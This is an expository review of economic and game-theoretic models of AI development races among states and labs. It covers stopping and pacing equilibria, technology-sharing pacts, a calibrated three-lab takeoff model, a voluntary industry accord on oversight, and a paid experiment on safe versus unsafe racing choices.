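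Suppose a state is behind and sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Winning spares it a loss equal to its enmity, e, while a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − e. It therefore deploys if w × e is greater than d × (1 − e). If w is 0.39 and d is 0.11, it deploys when enmity is above 0.22. If poor technology lowers w to 0.04 and d is unchanged, enmity has to be above 0.73.

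The main result follows the same logic. If the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners while it is behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because with more knowledge the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this cuts the risk of each attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent. Helping such a laggard catch up could therefore make the world safer, although the draft suggests that reducing enmity may be the better policy.

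Partial safety improvements can also backfire in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the states avoid deploying their strongest versions if each attempt carries a 21 percent risk of disaster. If research cuts that risk to 16 percent, the states deploy those versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises.

### A bargain that enforces itself

The states in that model respond only to each other's current knowledge, so neither can reward the other for having held back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact that depends on past behaviour. The leader shares its older AI discoveries, and in return the laggard does no research of its own. If either breaks the pact, both race from then on. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states that have renounced nuclear weapons use civilian nuclear technology.

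Whether the pact works can depend on the size of the lead. In one example, it works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader isn't worried enough about the laggard to share.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race sometimes fails where sharing technology succeeds. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before it fell too far behind. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement.

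### Stopping for good

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, which is the technology of whichever firm is further ahead. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped. If the firm continues for another month, all its later profits will be higher, but it may lose them all in a disaster. If the month would raise profits by 3 percent, the firm should continue if the risk of disaster is 2 percent but stop if it is 4 percent. In general, it should stop when the proportional gain in profit from advancing no longer exceeds the hazard rate (here, the monthly risk of disaster). The discount rate does not affect this decision because the gain and the risk apply to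 the same future profits.

This condition gives an upper bound on the frontier. If one of two level firms stops when the condition first holds for both, the other sees it and has no reason to continue alone. Each firm would rather have both stop than both continue, and either can bring that about by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes past this point if firms observe each other perfectly and their rationality is common knowledge.

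The lower bound is the point where a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival is still at the starting line, would stop. No equilibrium ends earlier, because the last firm still advancing has at least as much to gain from continuing as the monopolist would.

In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. For one set of illustrative values, the formulas give these stopping points and the accumulated chances of disaster:

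| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for two firms that can commit to stopping together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound (monopolist) | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound (two level firms) | 3.5 | 78% |

With these values, the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute is at the upper bound. Both firms would do better if they stopped at 1.0, but at that point a firm that continues alone still increases its profits at a rate of 0.8 against a hazard of 0.3, so if one stopped, its rival would carry on. Perfect observation limits the race, but the firms can still reach a very dangerous point before they stop.

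### When news of a stop arrives late

When one firm stops, its rival may not find out at once. Until the rival does, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger the rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster occurs.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long is long enough for a simple case. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's, r is the discount rate, and the hazard λ is constant and higher than α. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

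(λ − α + β)/(rα).

In the paper's example, r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so the critical delay is 15 units of time. If the unit is a year, a hazard of 1 means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year of racing. Racing forever is then worth about 1.2 years of current profit, while an immediate stop by both firms is worth 10 years. Because a mutual stop is worth so much more, a firm is willing to stop first even if it expects to wait years for its rival to respond.

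With shorter detection delays, each firm still prefers that the other stop first, and both may continue past the upper bound while they wait. But the firm that holds out gains only the extra profit it earns before the news arrives, and both lose more the longer they both continue. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast and some further conditions hold, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

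### When a rival might never stop

Doubt about a rival's rationality does more damage than delay. Suppose that each firm is either rational or a type that never stops, and that neither knows the other's type. Two rational firms can then both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope that the other will follow when it learns of this.

The next table keeps the numbers from the last example and gives each firm only an 8 percent chance of being rational. The entries are expected payoffs in years of current profit. In the two middle columns, a rational rival stops at the agreed time. In the last two, it races until it learns that the firm has stopped.

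| Average delay | Stop as agreed | Wait for proof that the rival stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 2 years | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, a firm does better by stopping as agreed than by waiting for proof, because it would probably have to race for years before the proof came. A two-year delay is short enough that waiting is better, so both firms wait for proof that never comes. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.

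With a six-month detection delay, the agreed stop still fails, but a rational rival would now respond quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile. As the delay shrinks, early stopping therefore disappears at about 2.3 years and returns in this other form at just under seven months.

The recovery is only partial, since with a six-month detection delay, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 90 percent. With instant detection, that limit falls to about 30 percent, and in the best equilibria one firm stops first and the other always follows. The example also requires very little trust, because the danger is so extreme that a successful stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

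### Slowing down and resuming

The analysis so far assumes that the danger ends when development stops, but AI already in use could remain dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if it does, a firm should stop once the proportional gain in profit is no more than the growth rate of the hazard divided by r + λ. A high but constant hazard would therefore never stop the race. Firms already facing severe danger also have less future profit to protect, so they accept additional risk more readily.

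*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes this lasting danger and lets two firms change their speed at any time, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, where g is between 0 and 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Firms that advance along the threshold, at speed g, are pacing. A firm above the threshold can pause until the threshold catches up, but it remains in danger until then.

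The calculation is easiest if the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. Suppose two equally advanced firms start on the threshold. If both advance at full speed, profits grow at rate α − β, with α and β as before.

- If both pace forever, profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, and each firm's expected payoff is 1/[r − g(α − β)] times its current profit.
- If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard acts like a higher discount rate, so the payoff is 1/[r + λ − (α − β)].

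Pacing is at least as good as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means that

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the firms are jointly better off pacing when the hazard exceeds 5 percent a year. With a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years at a hazard of 2 percent, 10 at 5 percent and 7.7 at 8 percent.

This comparison shows which course both firms would prefer, but not which one they will follow. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm responds to the current capabilities and level of safety. They find two cutoffs:

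| Constant hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 5% to 15% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison because a firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, so it won't accept a pact that offers less.

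The upper cutoff is the level of danger above which a firm benefits from slowing down alone. For each year at speed g instead of 1, the firm loses 1 − g units of progress and therefore (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slowed down too, the firm would get some of that back, because its rival's progress reduces its profits at rate β. If the rival doesn't, slowing down is worthwhile only if the danger avoided outweighs the full loss. Between 5 and 15 percent, both firms therefore prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt.

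If the hazard increases with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. They then apply the cutoffs to this effective hazard.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because it raises the speed at which firms can advance without any risk, so they give up less growth by holding back. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 2 and 6 percent. In the trade-off models, by contrast, better safety technology could lead developers to go faster.

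Pacing isn't always possible once firms have gone too far. In the example, with a hazard of 8 percent, two firms that are level will pause only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. If it will take longer, both prefer to keep racing, because pausing would mean giving up years of growth while still being exposed to the danger.

Cooperation doesn't always make development safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms can respond to the whole history of each other's behaviour, they can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The example meets their conditions at a hazard of 8 percent, so two firms that cooperated only to maximise profits might choose a plan with some risk of disaster over one with none.

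### Hidden internal models

AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the capability, and it creates neither profit nor danger.

Two firms can still agree to pace, with each threatening to race if it finds the other has sped up. But during the lag, a firm that cheats can build a lead that its rival can't erase. If the lag is a year and g is 0.5, the cheating firm will be half a year's full-speed progress ahead when its rival finds out. Pacing fails if the profit from this lead outweighs the danger of the race that follows.

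With the values used above and a discount rate of 15 percent, the longest lag at which pacing survives rises steeply with the hazard, from about six months at a hazard of 5.5 percent a year to one year at 6 percent, three years at 8 percent and nearly six years at 10 percent. At a hazard of 15 percent or more, pacing survives any lag, because a firm would rather pace than race whatever its rival does. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

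Firms could shorten the lag by letting outsiders monitor their internal work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The benefit may be larger than their calculation implies, since a real internal model could cause harm before its release.

### Knowing capabilities and observing restraint

These results are consistent with the 2013 finding that developers can become more dangerous when they know more about each other, because the two concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, developers learn how capable their rivals are, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found can make them either more or less careful. This knowledge can't help them keep an agreement, because by the time anyone could discover a breach, all the developers have already made their choices.

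In the dynamic models, developers learn whether a rival has kept its word, and can hold back in return if it has. Stafford and Trager point out that information about behaviour can therefore make everyone better off, a benefit that static models leave out. They also find that technology sharing can work even when the leader can't check whether the laggard is doing secret research, for instance because the payoff from winning is far off and accidents would do a lot of damage.

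Information about capabilities can also be helpful when it reveals behaviour, since a developer whose models have suddenly improved has probably not been holding back. But in *Racing to Ruin*, faster news of a rival's behaviour can destroy an agreement to stop. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, openness may also give a weak laggard the knowledge it needs to become a capable and reckless one.

An evaluator might be able to separate the two kinds of information by reporting only whether a developer has stayed below an agreed limit. Rivals would learn whether the developer had kept its promise, but not exactly how far ahead or behind it was. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models can test this idea, because their firms all have the same known top speed and no hidden differences in ability.

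### Two firms and a known hazard

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, but they note that the upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more, because each firm that stops knows that all the others will see it. Trust is harder to extend to a larger group. If a firm has four rivals and each is independently 90 percent likely to respond to restraint, the chance that all four will respond is only 66 percent.

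The firms also can't influence safety research, which advances at rate g whether they race or pause. Some of that research may need access to the most advanced models, so slowing down could slow safety as well. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever firms paced, the hazard in the example would have to reach 7 percent a year, instead of 5, before pacing was better than racing. If firms used a pause to move researchers into safety work, g would rise and the hazard threshold would fall. Development is also free in the model, although a slower pace would save a real company a great deal of money.

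The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. A disagreement could be enough to prevent pacing. In the example, a firm that puts the hazard at 8 percent a year wants both firms to pace. A rival that puts it at 3 percent expects to earn more by racing, and it can race whatever the first firm believes.

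## Attempts to put numbers into the models

Much depends on the hazard, so the source of a model's numbers matters. Most of the numbers in the previous sections only illustrate a mechanism. In a group of papers from November 2026, the economist Li Gan instead chooses numbers to fit one scenario, in which three labs are close to building AI that surpasses human experts.

### Estimated, fitted and assumed values

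Estimating a parameter means calculating it from observations. For example, Fernández Domingos and Han used people's choices in an experiment to estimate how strongly players imitate each other.

A modeller can fit a parameter to a judgment by taking a figure that somebody believes, such as a 75 percent chance of disaster, and finding the value that makes the model reproduce it. The fitted value is then only as reliable as that judgment. A modeller can also assume a parameter, which just means picking a value that seems reasonable.

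Economists call a model calibrated when its parameters are chosen to match target figures, whether those figures are data or judgments, so a calibrated model may contain no data. None of the race models discussed so far, including Gan's, has parameters estimated from the observed behavior of AI developers.

### Three labs in a takeoff

Gan models the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Both milestones come from *How to pace the US frontier*, policy proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026.

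Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, puts 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. With 50 percent going to capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, so a lab that halves its share for capability research finishes only about four months later.

The danger has two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, and depends on how far capability advances. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both. At the 5 percent share, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by about 64 percent. Slower development gives this knowledge more time to grow but prolongs exposure to state hazard. With Gan's numbers, the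 extra knowledge usually outweighs the longer exposure.

A disaster at any lab leaves all of them with nothing. Otherwise, each lab gets a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π, which Gan sets at 3B, for commercial leadership. Each month that a lab is ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

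### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Suppose all N labs take a month longer and this lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by V. If V is 0.01, the chance of avoiding disaster rises by about 1 percent of its previous value.

Under a common rule, every lab arrives a month later and nobody's odds of winning change. The only cost is waiting, which reduces the value of the outcome by the monthly discount rate r. The labs therefore accept the delay if

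V ≥ r.

A lab that delays alone faces a different calculation:

- It lowers the industry's hazard by only V/N, because its rivals are as dangerous as before.
- It loses r by waiting.
- Its chance of winning falls from 1/N by about κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the lab's expected payoff without a disaster, B + Π/N, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

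The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, and π is one half. If one of the three labs delays by a month, the wait reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent. The delay also lowers its chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. The lab gets only a third of V in return for this 2.75 percent loss, so V must be at least 8.3 percent for the delay to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, V need only be at least 0.25 percent.

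In the baseline, V falls as labs put less into research. Racing labs stop slowing down when V reaches 8.3 percent, while labs under a common rule keep slowing until it reaches 0.25 percent.

### What the calibrated model produces

| Arrangement | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
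| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Ideal open source | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One lab at 0.06%, two free to race | 35% for the two | 20 months for the two | 57% |

The common rule almost stops research, yet the takeoff still ends in under six years because computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time. By the end, 0.06 percent of it is more than three times the computing power a racing lab uses for research at the start. The final models are also built with 51 more months of safety knowledge, which makes each step in capability about 80 times less dangerous. These results depend on labs continuing to buy chips at the same rate even though they can use hardly any for research.

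Foreign competitors would probably not wait 69 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The rule that caps the delay at 12 months is therefore more realistic, but it reduces risk by only 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for the unlimited rule.

V must reach 5.0 percent with two labs and 10.6 percent with four to meet the condition for accepting a month's delay. Gan keeps the industry's total hazard at any given research share the same for both numbers of labs, so the extra risk with four labs comes entirely from faster research.

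Under ideal open source, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and the contest ends. A lab's research also brings everyone's arrival forward, so the lab gets only a third of the usual time saving from it, which matches the third of the hazard it counts. The lab therefore makes the same trade-off as under a common rule. Gan notes that real releases come with delays, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what labs publish. The model covers only loss of control over AI, so it also leaves out harm by people who misuse published findings.

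If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. About 14 of those 18 percentage points come from the lab's own development becoming much safer, and only about four from its rivals slowing down. With a smaller prize, the rivals might speed up instead.

### Why the contest explains 91 percent of the gap, or 39

The gap between racing and a common rule has two causes. Labs compete for the prize, and each counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Gan tries to measure how much of the gap is due to competition for the prize.

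Counting only a third of its hazard triples each of a lab's private reasons to hurry. Without the contest, such a lab would need V to be 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 percent. A lab that competed but counted all of its hazard would need V to be 0.25 + 2.5, or 2.75 percent. With both causes present, the figure is 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent.

| Order of removal | Start | After the first removal | After both |
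|---|---|---|---|
| Contest first | 75% | 12% | 6% |
| Uncounted hazard first | 75% | 33% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 points, or 91 percent of the gap. Removing it second lowers the risk by the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. Both calculations are correct. They differ because each cause strengthens the other, so removing either one first also removes their joint effect. Gan also reports the average, 65 percent, but this is a convention for dividing the joint effect and doesn't measure a separate contribution.

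### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's worked example |
| Disaster probability at full speed | 75% | The same example |
| Number of labs | 3 | The same example |
| Disaster probability after a 12-month pause | 40% | The same example, where it describes another policy |
| Productivity of safety research | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
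| Research share when racing | 50% | Assumed |
| Contest sensitivity (κ) | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% |
| Safety share | 5% | Assumed |
| Prize's share of the total | 50% | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |

The AI Futures Project presents its figures as what imaginary risk assessors might conclude, "for the sake of example", and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Its staff had spent about a week on the proposals. Other people's estimates vary widely. Gan cites Ryan Greenblatt, who also gives 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, and surveys of AI researchers in which the median answers were 5 to 10 percent.

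Gan takes the 40 percent figure from the AI Futures Project's example but applies it to a different policy. In the example, it is the risk under a regime in which outside assessors judge each company's safety case, its argument that its work is safe enough. Such a regime would encourage companies to withdraw misaligned models, choose safer designs, and slow down late in the takeoff, when time is most valuable. Gan assigns the same 40 percent to a 12-month pause at the very beginning, with no growth in computing power and safety research at its usual 5 percent. This treats all of the regime's benefit as the result of extra time, which may make safety research look more productive than the original judgment implies.

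To set contest sensitivity, κ, Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, calculates that V is 8.3 percent at that point, and chooses κ so that the contest accounts for whatever part of V discounting and uncounted hazard don't. Labs might also hurry because customers pay more for better models, or because their leaders think the risk is far below 75 percent. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the payoffs and assumes that labs know the hazard, so κ also includes the effects of any such reasons, which may be large.

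The model's assumption about growth in computing power has some support from data. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. However, that trend covers only training, while the model uses the growth of all the computing power a lab owns.

### Where the fit fails

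Labs do not choose 50 percent research at any value of κ if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Each month of a short takeoff carries more danger, so an extra month adds more exposure. At a 50 percent research share, safety knowledge adds 10.8 percentage points to V in an 18-month takeoff, and exposure subtracts 2.6. In a nine-month takeoff, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4. V also starts to fall as research increases, so a lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible.

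If κ stays at 0.075, labs still race in a nine-month takeoff, putting the maximum of 95 percent into research, and the risk is 77 percent. But 13 months is also within the range of medians, 9 to 18 months, that the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model gives for this period.

The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, V at the 50 percent research share is only 0.63 percent, below the 0.75 percent that labs with no contest would need to accept more delay. They would therefore put more than half their computing power into research even if a lottery decided who won the prize, and contest sensitivity would have to be negative to hold them at 50 percent. Gan argues that the model should use a higher risk than the researchers' medians of 5 to 10 percent because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. But if lab leaders share the researchers' view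 of the risk, their haste is not evidence of a fierce contest.

Between these extremes, the contest accounts for less of the gap as the risk falls. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, it accounts for 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second. The fit is also sensitive to the 40 percent judgment, and would fail again if the pause left a risk of 50 percent instead.

### What measurement could add

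*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer can depend on the share of computing power used for research. At 50 percent, customers are the better source if they can use all the computing power that research releases after the takeoff. Above about 64 percent, capability research is the better source even if customers can use all of it. In one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which favours taking the extra from capability research.

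The same accounts don't show why labs hurry. If Gan refits the race to a 75 percent research share, the racing risk rises only from 75 to 79 percent, and κ again includes the effect of every unexplained reason for haste. To estimate κ, researchers would need evidence of how much a head start increases a lab's later success, separately from the quality of its models.

The productivity of safety research is even harder to estimate, and Gan says in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a regulator to promise both low risk and limited delay. The last model's hazard starts out 57 times too high, so safety knowledge has to halve it 5.8 times. This takes about 17 months at the fitted productivity if all computing power goes to safety. Development may last at most 30 months, so the regulator cannot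 promise both if productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value. The required productivity is actually higher, because the lab also needs computing power to build the AI.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe it as voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises four layers of control:

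- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment,
- a team that checks that the monitoring works,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text leaves open whether any of this should become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't prescribe a common auditor or testing method, and Gan adds that it sets no penalties. In December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) limits the speed of development.

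Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. This conclusion follows almost directly from how the model represents the accord. Audits can affect only safety effort, which the model holds at 5 percent, so Gan raises that share by hand to see what audits might achieve.

If every lab puts 25 percent into safety, the racing risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, even though labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent under Gan's formulas, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. The remaining reduction is slightly larger than if a single lab adopted the common rule's pace.

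The accord sets no minimum for safety spending, and the model can't predict how much labs would spend in response to the audits. Customers bring in no revenue in the model, so a lab free to choose would move all of its computing power into safety. Gan prevents this by fixing the share that goes to safety, which means labs in the model can't raise that share in response to audits, as the audits are supposed to make them do.

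Audits could also slow development directly. The accord commits companies to fixing the problems their auditors find, and a company that held back an AI system for repairs would arrive later, even with the same research share. In the formal model, the arrival date depends only on research, so repairs take no time.

Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail as well, because each lab would gain by breaking it. But labs in Gan's model choose their research share once and can't respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and voluntary pacing sometimes lasts. Outside evaluators make it easier to sustain by revealing hidden progress. The accord's auditors could do the same if rivals learned of their findings, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

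## Experiments with people, language models and role-play

Every model of an AI race predicts how developers choose between speed and safety. Developers rarely let anyone observe them making this choice, so researchers have instead studied the choices made by language models, volunteers playing for money, and people role-playing as presidents and chief executives.

### A race between paid volunteers

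Fernández Domingos and Han turned the evolutionary model of safe and unsafe developers into a two-player online game. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy", and the instructions didn't mention AI. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved a company 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.

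In each round, both players earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

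These are the expected earnings of players who never change their choice:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5 |
| **Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk** | 109 | 61 |
| **Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk** | 49 | 27 |
| **Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk** | 12 | 7 |

Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent cuts these earnings by three-quarters for a player who always chooses Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore predicted more Safe choices at 90 percent. They also predicted that Unsafe play would be related to a player's general taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six coin-flip gambles. They preregistered both hypotheses, recording them before collecting data so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

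Neither prediction came true. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a few points, but a large one is unlikely. The gambles people picked didn't predict their choices in the race either.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, after they saw that behaviour differed from their original model. Its players chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages clearly show this one. The difference is only just statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.049, and is no longer significant in regressions that account for personal characteristics. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group came from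 South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, although nationality didn't predict Unsafe play.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on.

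The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the fullest regression, a rival's Unsafe choice has a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who chose Safe in the last round and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 65 percent. The effect appears in all four regressions that include the rival's last move.

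The evidence about position is much thinner. In the fullest regression, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players who are ahead choose Unsafe less. If the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Both figures also apply only after a round in which both players were Safe. Combining the coefficients of the fullest regression gives a different effect after other rounds:

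| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind, if it is 50% when level |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 57% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% |
| Both Unsafe | 45% |

After choosing Unsafe, players who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again than players who were ahead. The top row covers fewer than half of the decisions, since people chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. In the simpler regressions, where position has the same effect after every round, being ahead is also associated with slightly more Unsafe play, though not significantly.

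These numbers may understate the effect of falling behind. People who habitually choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so, so risk-takers are overrepresented among the leaders. This can hide any tendency of other players to choose Unsafe when they are behind. The regressions only partly correct for this. Experimenters could separate the effect of falling behind from players' habits by giving a randomly chosen player a head start.

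Trailing players also have a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. A player who is too far behind to win can't suffer a setback, and when the rival chooses Unsafe, that player gets 2 units a round by doing the same and 0.6 by choosing Safe.

According to the paper's title, falling behind drives unsafe development. The data are compatible with that, but they better support a different claim, that people respond to a rival's shortcuts by taking their own. Even for this claim, the evidence is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline and yields a p-value of 0.057 for the rival's last move and 0.064 for position. They warn that their results are associations and don't isolate causes, so "drives" is too strong. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play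 came from competition and how much from the higher pay per round.

### Four strategies fitted afterwards

To interpret the choices, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, open with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, and open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move.

Always playing Safe does badly in this model. Against an always Safe rival, a copier that opens with Unsafe plays Safe from then on and finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race, its single Unsafe move carries a risk of only 10 percent, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. The copier can expect about 99 units, whereas two always Safe players would get 59 each.

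When the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, losing the race can leave a player better off than winning it. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a player that opens with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind but keeps about 17 units after nine rounds, while the winner's expected payoff is only 12 because a setback is likely. Opening with Safe and then copying is the only equilibrium strategy at this level of risk, and a population that follows it rarely takes shortcuts.

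If players reliably copy whoever earns more, the model predicts 99 percent Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60, and 2 percent at 90, according to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Real players chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The model fits them best when imitation is so weak and noisy that a player copies someone who earns 10 units more with a probability of 0.525, only slightly above chance. A model with that much noise tends to produce middling rates anyway, so the fit is poor evidence that people were using these four strategies.

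### A private setback

In the experiment, a setback harms only the winner who took the risk, so participants didn't have to weigh the danger from a rival's shortcuts. The experiment therefore doesn't test the 2013 model, Fudenberg and Koh's models or any other in which one developer's disaster ruins its rivals.

Making the setback wipe out both players would make little difference by itself. As in the evolutionary model, a Safe player who loses to an always Unsafe rival has little left to protect, about 5 units in this case. A proper test would also have to give the loser something worth keeping.

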